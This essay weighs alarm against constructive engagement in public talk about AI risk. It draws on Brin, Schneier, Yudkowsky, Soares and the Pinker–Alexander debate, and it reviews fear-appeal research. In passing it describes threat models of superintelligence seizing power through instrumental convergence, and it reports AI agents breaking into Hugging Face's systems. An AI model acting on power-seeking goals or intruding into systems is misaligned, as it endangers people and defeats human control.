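# Alarm and constructive engagement in public argument about AI risk

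## What the dispute is about

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous disagree about how to talk about it. Some emphasize the danger and want the public to feel fear, or at least urgency. Others reply that fear is useless or harmful, and that the effort should go into institutions that could keep AI in check. The disagreement became public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, when well-known researchers signed two short documents. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

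In the blog post *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction writer, criticized AI's "brilliant inventors" for "now hand-wringing and calling for an AI 'moratorium'" while ignoring the methods that had, over the last couple of centuries, made powerful people answer to those they used to rule. The magazine Amazing Stories reprinted the post without a date, but it was probably written in the autumn of 2023. It announces Brin's appearance on Team Human, the podcast of the media critic Douglas Rushkoff, and that episode, *David Brin*, came out on 2 August 2023. The reprint appears next to a list of new books for 1 November.

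Brin was already making this complaint in April 2023, when he told an interviewer on a podcast from the engineering company Jacobs (2023) that the "brilliant guys in AI" were wringing their hands and writing petitions. He kept making it after the petition. In March 2024 he objected to "relentless, hand-wringing discussions" about how to regulate AI, and that August he repeated in *Contemplating life* (Brin, 2024) that hardly anyone in the field would look at how societies had restrained their rulers.

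Brin (2023) supports the insult with an argument in *Danger, the skAI is falling!*, a post of 13 April. He could name only one scientific moratorium that had worked. In the 1970s almost all the major laboratories doing recombinant genetic engineering (splicing together DNA from different sources) stopped for some months and agreed on safety procedures, an episode now known as Asilomar, after the Californian conference centre. Brin says it worked because the important players were few and known, their governments went along, and practical safety measures were already on the table. He sees none of those conditions in AI, where a laboratory that keeps working in secret gains from everyone else's pause. He adds that the warnings of Robert Oppenheimer and the petitions of Leo Szilard, both physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb, changed nothing, and that a balance of power between armed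 rivals prevented nuclear war.

That history is open to challenge, and Brin partly challenges it himself. He writes in the same post that the balance of power "would never have worked without such somber warnings" as the films *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which moved citizens to demand care from the people holding the launch keys. So he thinks warnings are useless only when they come without a workable method, and that narrower claim is harder to dismiss.

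### Three positions

Alarm is a way of speaking about AI that puts the danger first and tries to make people afraid or urgent. The danger is usually existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It is usually expected to come from superintelligence, an AI that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything. Even without malice, such a system would get rid of people in pursuit of a goal that left them out. dw2blog, whose writer shares the worry, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a 2026 book excerpt in Metro Silicon Valley, Brin quotes Geoffrey Hinton,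 a Nobel laureate who helped to found the field, on "the alarm bell I'm ringing".

The case for urgency does not require a high probability of catastrophe. Risk analysts commonly multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people counts as much as the certain death of eight million. But that probability is hard to establish because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. They also found many of the papers' claims bold and poorly supported. Their search stopped in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where the best-known alarmists make their case, so this finding is more a criticism of the academic literature than of Yudkowsky or Soares.

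Critics of alarm say it does damage or crowds out something better. Some want attention on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, job loss, disinformation and injury to vulnerable users. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued this in response to the May statement. They suspected that most of its signatories thought runaway AI was some way off, and they asked for more weight on the urgent risks. Other critics don't dispute the size of the danger but object to how it is presented. Brin's main example is a 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma" by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, who told their audience that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction. Brin quipped that a loaded question about Beanie Babies could get the same result, but this was a remark about polling,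 not an analysis of the survey. He was more bothered that the pair described one problem after another and then admitted they had no solutions.

Constructive engagement prioritizes what people and institutions can do about AI. Brin's version is reciprocal accountability, in which rivals expose and check one another's wrongdoing, and Brin (2026) would extend it to AI systems that hold each other to account. In *AiLIEN MINDS*, Brin criticizes "giddy optimists" as sharply as "glowering doomers" and asks both to "examine what already works". Constructive engagement can also include alarm, since a speaker can state the worst and then propose a remedy, and the pause letter did propose one. Much of the disagreement between Brin and the letter's signatories is about whether that remedy could work, which is a question of policy more than of tone.

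### Why estimates of the risk do not settle it

People do not divide between favouring alarm and favouring calm according to how high they think the risk is.

Brin thinks the danger is grave but rejects alarm. In the Jacobs interview he calls Wall Street firms' trading programs, which he says are built to be insatiable, amoral and secretive, "the most potentially lethal problem in AI today". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds nearly the opposite combination of views. He doubts that systems like ChatGPT can ever amount to artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, yet he was among the most active promoters of the pause. His position is consistent because the letter also dealt with harms that much less capable machines could do, as Brin grants. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the extinction statement but doubted that a pause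 would be effective. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, signed the same statement though he did not believe that AI threatens extinction.

Two people can agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and still disagree about whether raising public alarm helps, so better forecasts would not end the argument. Settling that disagreement requires knowing how warnings affect the people who hear them and the institutions that might act on them.

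### One sentence, two readings

Schneier's case shows how much framing matters. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue a message stresses, and it can change how people judge the same facts. According to the very short May statement, mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority alongside other ...". The statement included no probability, no date and no guidance on what anyone should do.

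In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a post of 1 June 2023, Schneier explains what he thought he was signing. He had focused on the statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as it does on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He took the message to be that AI was worth taking seriously but not worth a panic. The coverage surprised him, with headlines such as "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" in the New York Times and "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn" from the BBC. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and added that he ought to learn not to sign group statements.

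The newspapers did not misquote the statement. It presupposes a risk of extinction, since otherwise there would be nothing to mitigate, and editors will put that part in a headline. But the coverage turned a request about priorities into a prediction by experts, and at least one of those experts, Schneier, did not believe it. It is not known how many other signatories read the statement as he did, but his example is enough to show that the number of signatures, though commonly used this way, is not a count of experts who expect AI to kill everyone.

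### The separate claims inside the critique

Critics who call alarm about AI risk "hand-wringing" are making several accusations at once, and other critics have added more. These accusations involve different mechanisms, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Brin's own accusation is mainly that warnings paralyse people. In the April post he describes "super smart hand-wringers" guiding the public "downward to despair". On his view, people who hear of a threat too large for them to affect will stop listening or give up. Researchers can test this psychological claim by frightening people, offering only some of them a useful response, and comparing what the two groups do.

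As a claim about public opinion, the charge of distraction depends on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. If people can only worry about so much, every headline about extinction pushes biased software or job loss further down the list. The charge fails if worry about one kind of harm tends to spread to the other. But the critics whom Bareis and colleagues describe are also concerned about research effort and regulators' time and money. They could still be right about those, which opinion polls do not measure.

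Some critics also suspect that warnings about AI serve as advertising. In the Metro Silicon Valley excerpt, Brin quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying "The paranoia is the marketing," meaning that people who fear a product will believe it is powerful. Rushkoff titled a monologue "AI Panic = AI Hype", and the notes to his Team Human podcast episode *Gary Marcus* compare the industry's warnings to a coordinated money grab. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) is more measured and lists business revenue as the motive of one faction among several. People tend to confuse why someone issues a warning with who profits from it. A company's share price can rise even when the warning is sincere, and a warning can be true even if the motive for issuing it is cynical.

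Some critics fear that warnings about AI risk radicalise people. A listener convinced that a few laboratories are about to kill everyone may come to see violence against them as self-defence, and a government convinced of the same thing may resort to emergency powers. This is hard to study because it concerns a few people at the extreme. A survey could find that warnings barely affect the average listener while missing the few who are radicalised.

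Another worry is that the warnings could influence AI models themselves. Language models learn from text that includes these warnings, along with decades of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. A model might learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. Brin makes a related point when he doubts that anyone can teach ethical values to minds that meet "innumerable counterexamples in their training sets". Researchers can test the worry directly by changing a model's training text and observing how it behaves.

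The last claim is that warnings fail to produce policy. Brin asked of the trading firms, "Do you actually think some petition is going to control them?" Bareis and colleagues also object to alarm, but they think talk of catastrophe is already shaping what legislators do, and they fear that it draws them towards speculative threats. These two objections cannot both be right about the same warning, because a warning would have to influence lawmakers to misdirect them.

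## The case for stating the worst risk plainly

Most objections to alarm concern its effects, but its defenders start from an obligation to inform. They argue that if someone sincerely believes a company's product may kill everyone, the people at risk are entitled to be told. Patients are similarly entitled to a diagnosis, because their lives are at stake and they can't decide what to do about a danger that is kept from them. The claim is arguably stronger for AI, because nobody chooses a patient's illness, whereas a few companies are choosing to build these systems and the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Those people can object, vote or campaign only if they know about the risk.

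This duty requires a speaker only to tell listeners accurately what he believes, how sure he is and why, and people who worry about AI believe quite different things. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Yudkowsky's co-author, has put the chance of extinction above 95%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated more than 10% within a decade, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Soares is being candid when he says "everyone dies", but Hubinger would mislead people if he said it without qualification, however good the cause.

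### Soft words

Softening a risk can also mislead people. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced spending plans for the company's charitable foundation, he wrote in general terms about challenges and "complex emergent effects". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #161 Part 2* that AI will bring a risk of killing everyone, and that people apparently cannot say so out loud even when describing the foundation's work.

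An economist who expects a few years of awkward retraining will use a word like "challenges", and so will someone who expects extinction, so a listener can't tell them apart. She may even conclude that the speaker doesn't expect extinction, since nobody who did would put it so mildly.

Mowshowitz has to assume that Altman expects something worse than "challenges". That is a fair guess, since Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Schneier signed it without expecting extinction, so a signature doesn't prove that the signer expects it. The headlines that surprised Schneier are also a reason to be careful with strong words, because the harsher term is not always more accurate. Plain speech means choosing words that let listeners work out what the speaker thinks. For many signatories, that would have meant giving a numerical estimate of the risk.

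### Waiting for a better moment

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no future breakthrough will make concern about AI respectable enough for everyone to voice it. His argument applies to cautious people who might accept the case for speaking plainly but still prefer to wait because they think warnings sound eccentric now.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight never reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Yudkowsky concludes that the students who were with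 others worried more about looking foolish than about being wrong.

When a fire alarm rings, nobody loses face by walking out, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. The alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, and Yudkowsky can't remember a single one in his life that turned out to be real. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says smoke coming from under a door is better evidence.

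Yudkowsky says nothing will alert the public that artificial general intelligence is close, because experts have not agreed on any milestone that would show this. The public also cannot rely on insiders to notice in time. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one.

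As Yudkowsky expected, AI milestones have not caused general alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that general intelligence was imminent: playing chess, playing Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has managed all of them, and each time most people carried on as before. The explainer's own example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and few people treated it as an alarm.

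Autumn 2026 is a harder case for him, because events then looked a good deal like a fire alarm. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he planned a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress, about six kept dropping in to ask how much time there was. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces the change to an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He says it reached a tipping point when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

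But Prospect's writer points out that Coxon said nothing new. Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, and Stephen Hawking had warned about it regularly. If Coxon's argument was old, then he mostly gave people permission to show concern, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room. So the episode supports Yudkowsky's mechanism better than his prediction. Something did finally make concern respectable, at least in Congress and for some weeks. But it took a break-in and a person willing to say publicly what he thought the danger was, and there would have been no such person if everyone had waited for an alarm before speaking.

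### Speaking as if the worry were normal

Soares bases practical advice on much the same psychology. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", even if they work in policy, where people are usually discreet. He thinks listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem.

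Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that his own worries were much bigger. He was afraid that superintelligence would wipe humanity out, and thought this could begin within about three years. Soares thinks the guests had mistaken their own discomfort for the official's.

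An official who agrees to dinner with the president of MIRI is not typical, so the guests may have been right about the next one. The advice would also work equally well for someone who was wrong, because listeners can learn from a speaker's confidence how the speaker feels about a belief, but very little about whether it is true. Latané and Darley's actors kept students in their seats by looking calm, although there was smoke. Presumably, a sufficiently confident actor could also have emptied a room that had no smoke in it.

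Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% can follow Soares and still be honest. They can be entirely confident that 10% is intolerable and say so without embarrassment, but it would be dishonest to sound sure that everyone will die.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky mean the title literally. They are close to sure that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. They propose a worldwide halt, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if they had to. Their bluntness is honest, but it is also needed to justify this proposal. A reader who has only heard about "challenges" will reasonably think the remedy insane. The proposal is proportionate only if the literal claim is true, so the writers can't soften the claim and keep the proposal.

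Mowshowitz thinks this approach worked. He reports that the book alone persuaded Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, that AI threatens human survival, and that this prepared him to react to the events of 2026. Casar's case shows that the approach can succeed, but a Harvard survey of the book's audience is a better guide to how often it does.

### Pinker and Alexander on the risk

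The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted stories of AI doom in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate. The terms were $5,000 against $1,000, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander published a long answer on 6 October, and on 23 November Pinker returned to the subject at several times the length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The two men argued both about whether AI will kill everyone and about how each side had been talking about it, often in the same paragraph.

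Pinker's first argument about the risk itself is that his opponents treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He says his case needs nothing more. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, on tests from grammar to software engineering. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, who "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans, even though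 a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Their mock argument was that size has many dimensions and every object is big in some ways and small in others.

The record supports Alexander here. Aaronson's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) describes an email argument in which GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker and the sceptics more, while its abilities impressed Aaronson and Alexander more. Alexander recalls that Pinker was still unimpressed in 2023, when chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker now admits he underestimated language models.

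Still, only half of Pinker's argument fails along with those predictions. Alexander's reply refutes the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it does not by itself answer the point about experiment. A machine that reasons better than any person may still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, and how much that slows it down matters a great deal to forecasts of a sudden takeover.

Pinker also objects that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His usual target is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that destroys humanity because it wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The standard answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain where a dangerous goal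 would come from. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in the novelist's voice, says Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. It also says Pinker argues that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves.

Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes with approval. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a related complaint Pinker had made that year, that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

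Long chains of argument are indeed weaker than they feel. Suppose an argument for doom has five steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% a step, it is about 3%. Pinker's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a confident forecast, but it does not bring the probability near zero. The 33% figure matches Alexander's upper estimate, and he would add that his own chain is short.

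### Pinker and Alexander on manners

Alexander accuses Pinker of making or sharing claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that the rest of us should laugh them out of the room. He calls this writing "dishonorable". He agrees with Pinker that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but says he wanted one for the satisfaction of reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage. Pinker replies that he never called Alexander names, that he admires him, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But he stands by calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

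That distinction is sound as a rule of argument, but it is less help to the student in the smoke-filled room. He is afraid of looking foolish, and when a famous professor calls his fear preposterous, it hardly matters that the professor meant the fear and not him. Pinker is well placed to see this, because a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, the things that everyone knows that everyone knows, and common knowledge is the subject of his latest book (listed in a podcast introduction in Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*).

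Yet if blunt speech is a duty, it is a duty for sceptics too. If Pinker finds a scenario preposterous, he is being candid when he says so. The fair part of Alexander's complaint concerns the remarks on sex and lifestyle, which would have no bearing on AI even if they were true.

Their other disagreement about how to discuss AI risk concerns what Pinker calls the difference between AI safety and AI doom. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and concedes that he did not foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. He thinks these risks call for careful engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and that doom scenarios don't help. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it,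 and that neither wants to ban it now, though Alexander would accept a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans if safety research fails.

It would be easy to conclude that they differ only in tone, but I don't think the difference in tone can stand alone.

Engineers usually make a product safe by studying its failures. If Pinker is right about the risk, AI companies can do the same, and frightening the public adds nothing. If Alexander is right, the first serious failure may leave nobody alive to study it, and a speaker who presents the problem as ordinary engineering misdescribes it.

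Pinker does have one argument about how people warn about AI that holds however large the risk is. He observes that many of the people driving the race to release AI products came from the community that had been warning about them. This counts against the assumption that frightened people will act cautiously, although the race might have happened without these people.

### From a real danger to alarm

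Pinker's letter appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." Those two claims are consistent. A real danger justifies alarm only if people respond better when a speaker sets out to frighten them, and the duty of candour does not establish that they do. A doctor who has to give a patient a terrible prognosis can still do so calmly.

Soares is closer to that doctor than his reputation suggests. He advises people to talk about extinction as a sensible, widely shared concern, and any fear that follows comes from the content. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira (2026) interviewed Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who left a communications job at the UK's AI Security Institute so that she could speak freely about the danger. She has also criticised people who tell others the situation is totally hopeless. Her position is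 consistent, since hopelessness is a separate claim from danger and needs its own evidence.

A candid message can easily fail. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times essay, describes well how this happens. The speaker draws a rising line and calls it humanity's possible fate. He wants to prevent that fate but sounds as if he is prophesying it, and a man who runs ahead shouting about what is coming looks mad. Most people will have met someone like this, but the description is an essayist's impression, not a measurement.

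A message can also be effective without being candid. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might well achieve more by announcing that everyone will die. But he would be choosing words for their effect rather than their accuracy, which is what defenders of plain speech accuse people who soften the risk of doing. He could not then consistently object when those people speak of "challenges".

Most defenders of blunt warnings deny that they have to choose between telling the truth and being effective, because they believe the plain truth works best. Soares's dinner story is meant to show this. But their belief is a prediction about how listeners will respond, and if it is wrong, speakers still owe people the truth and have to find a better way of telling it.

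## How fear affects what people do

Since the 1950s psychologists have tested whether frightening people changes what they do. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. Most of the fear appeals they have studied concern health risks such as smoking, cancer and HIV. Researchers have also begun to test messages about AI, but the older body of research is far larger, and it bears directly on Brin's claim that warnings without a workable method lead people to despair.

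### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

By the early 1990s, experiments on fear and persuasion seemed to conflict. In many, a more frightening message persuaded more people, but in others it persuaded fewer or even moved people away from what it recommended. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) tried to explain both outcomes with her extended parallel process model.

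In this model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to reach her. She ignores the message if the threat seems trivial or remote, but if it seems serious, she becomes afraid, and her fear leads her to judge efficacy. This includes response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy, the belief that she could carry it out. A smoker who is sure that quitting prevents cancer, but also sure that he can't quit, has high response efficacy and low self-efficacy.

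A frightened listener who believes she can do something about the danger will act on it. One who doubts this is still frightened, so she tries to reduce her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the speaker is exaggerating, or resent him for trying to manipulate her. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the same account to environmental as well as health risks. Witte argues that fear alone makes people reject a message, and that they accept it when they judge that the threat is real and that they can do something about it.

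Suppose a voter reads a warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years. One version of the warning ends there, while another adds that the Senate will vote next week on a (hypothetical) bill requiring independent safety tests for powerful models, that her senator is undecided, and that his office is taking calls. The model makes a prediction for each state of mind she might be in.

| | She believes that calling about the bill would help and that she can do it | She sees nothing useful that she can do |
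|---|---|---|
| **She thinks the threat is serious** | She phones the senator's office. | She stops reading about AI, or decides that the people warning her are cranks. |
| **She thinks the threat is remote** | She may approve of the bill, but she doesn't phone. | She scrolls past. |

Mentioning the bill can lead a frightened reader to make a phone call instead of avoiding the subject, but only if she believes the bill would work. If she expects foreign laboratories to carry on regardless, reading about it will leave her feeling just as helpless. The 2023 pause letter had the same problem, because a reader who agreed with Brin that no pause could hold would not have felt any more able to reduce the risk.

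The bill also does not prompt a voter to phone if she thinks the threat is remote. Someone who wanted her to phone would have to make her worry first, so Witte's model does not support a general preference for calm.

### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, which is a modest effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average recipient scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

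Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't, so they still worked without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, action or audience for which frightening people made things worse on average.

Individual experiments varied widely around those averages. In one anti-speeding experiment with 112 people, the more frightening advertisements contained no efficacy statement and left people's intentions 0.65 standard deviations worse than the comparison group's. The experiment was small, so this result may be due to chance, but campaigners can't assume that every frightening message will help.

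More fear did not help beyond a certain point. In 21 samples where researchers had tried at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way). A speaker whose listeners are already worried about AI may therefore gain little by describing extinction more vividly. Whether listeners think the danger could reach them seems to matter more. Messages that stressed only a threat's severity improved attitudes and intentions but did not reliably change behaviour, while messages that also stressed personal risk changed all three.

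### The objection that fear needs efficacy

The Dutch health psychologists Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) read the evidence much less favourably. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, they argue that fear appeals work only in rare circumstances and that people who feel unable to act respond defensively. They want experiments that randomly assign people to threatening or unthreatening messages, at both high and low efficacy, and then record what people do. Many of the experiments in the large meta-analyses recorded only attitudes or intentions.

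Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six studies that meet that standard. In those studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. This supports the claim that fear without efficacy has no effect, but it doesn't show that fear backfires.

The same six studies also count against skipping the alarm and going straight to solutions. Efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations when the threat was high, but offering people a remedy for something that didn't worry them had no effect.

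White and Albarracín (2018) replied to Kok's group in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*, arguing that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Dolores Albarracín had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, so this was partly a defence of her own results. Both sides think frightening messages do more when people believe they can respond, but they disagree about what happens when people don't believe this.

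Kok's group is right that researchers too rarely measure behaviour. The systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, in which fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study counted vaccinations. Participants saw a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and the study found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

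*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, to test which kind of efficacy matters. It covered intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they told people the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they were capable of the action made no difference (the effect was 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive effect of 0.23, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear without hope backfires, though only 17 comparisons tested this.

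But most of these figures compare different experiments, which also vary in topic, audience and much else. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy independently, a 1987 attempt to persuade women to exercise. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures for it, the threat worked best, at 1.42, when the message didn't mention efficacy, and didn't work at all when the message told the women only that they were capable of exercising. Each comparison included just 40 women, so the result doesn't overturn the averages, but it does show how little direct evidence there is about the claim that both camps accept.

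### Reminders of death

A warning about human extinction reminds people that they could die. Terror management theory, developed by the psychologists Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski, predicts how they will react. It holds that people keep their anxiety about death in check by believing in their own worth and in a culture that will outlast them. When reminded of death, they first push the thought away, often by disputing the information. Later they cling harder to whatever gives them self-esteem.

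If the theory is right, warnings about AI could strengthen the commitments they are meant to weaken. For example, an engineer who takes pride in building advanced AI might work even harder on it after hearing that it could kill everyone.

The fear-appeal experiments offer a partial test of the theory, because 89 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis received messages that explicitly mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions and found support for none. One was that mentioning death should weaken a message that asks people to give up something they take pride in, such as a tan. Such messages had an effect of −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't. The gap is in the predicted direction, and the prediction could still be true, but the second figure comes from only six samples and the margins of error overlap.

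The theory's basic laboratory finding is also in doubt. In a typical experiment, students who have just written about their own death judge a critic of their country more harshly than other students do. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 version and found no such effect, whether or not they had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. Until this dispute is resolved, the theory is weak grounds for predicting how the public will react to talk of extinction.

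### Evidence from climate change

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does. Much of the harm lies in the future, it would fall on everyone, and no individual can prevent it.

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared eleven short climate interventions in 63 countries and found that the best one depended on what they measured. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions most increased people's willingness to share information about climate change. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy more than those messages did. None of the interventions got people to work harder at a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and some got them to do less. Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so anyone who judges an alarming message by how widely people share it will probably overestimate its other effects.

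Some kinds of fear may also be more useful than others. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release, describes a study, led by Sarah Gradidge of Anglia Ruskin University, of 418 people in the UK. People who felt fearful supported climate policies more, and people who felt dread supported them less. The researchers describe dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, and suggest that it leaves people feeling powerless. If so, "AI will kill us unless we stop it" and "AI will kill us" could have opposite effects, though both are terrifying. But the study measured how people felt at that moment, whether or not they were thinking about the climate, and didn't try to frighten anyone. The link between dread and lower support may therefore have another explanation, such as gloomy people expecting less of government.

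Campaigners often try to make a distant danger vivid and personal. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this approach on 1,654 American parents. Some read a dry report on two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Others read the same content as a letter from a person living in 2050 or from their own child, with the child's name and age added by an AI system.

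The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy and did not detectably increase donations when parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. A letter from a parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which may have weakened what Witte calls response efficacy as concern rose.

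This trial tests whether vividness adds anything to the facts, not whether warning people is useful, because the comparison group also read about both futures. The researchers also dropped parents who hadn't read both futures, which left more parents in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480). Less patient readers may have given up on the letters, which would make the groups less alike.

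A different method had more success. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure, while an AI system suggested how to continue. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about cyberattacks on satellites. The writers felt closer to the problem than people who had read an expert's story about it, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Attitudes to policy moved by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding but by 0.54 for satellites.

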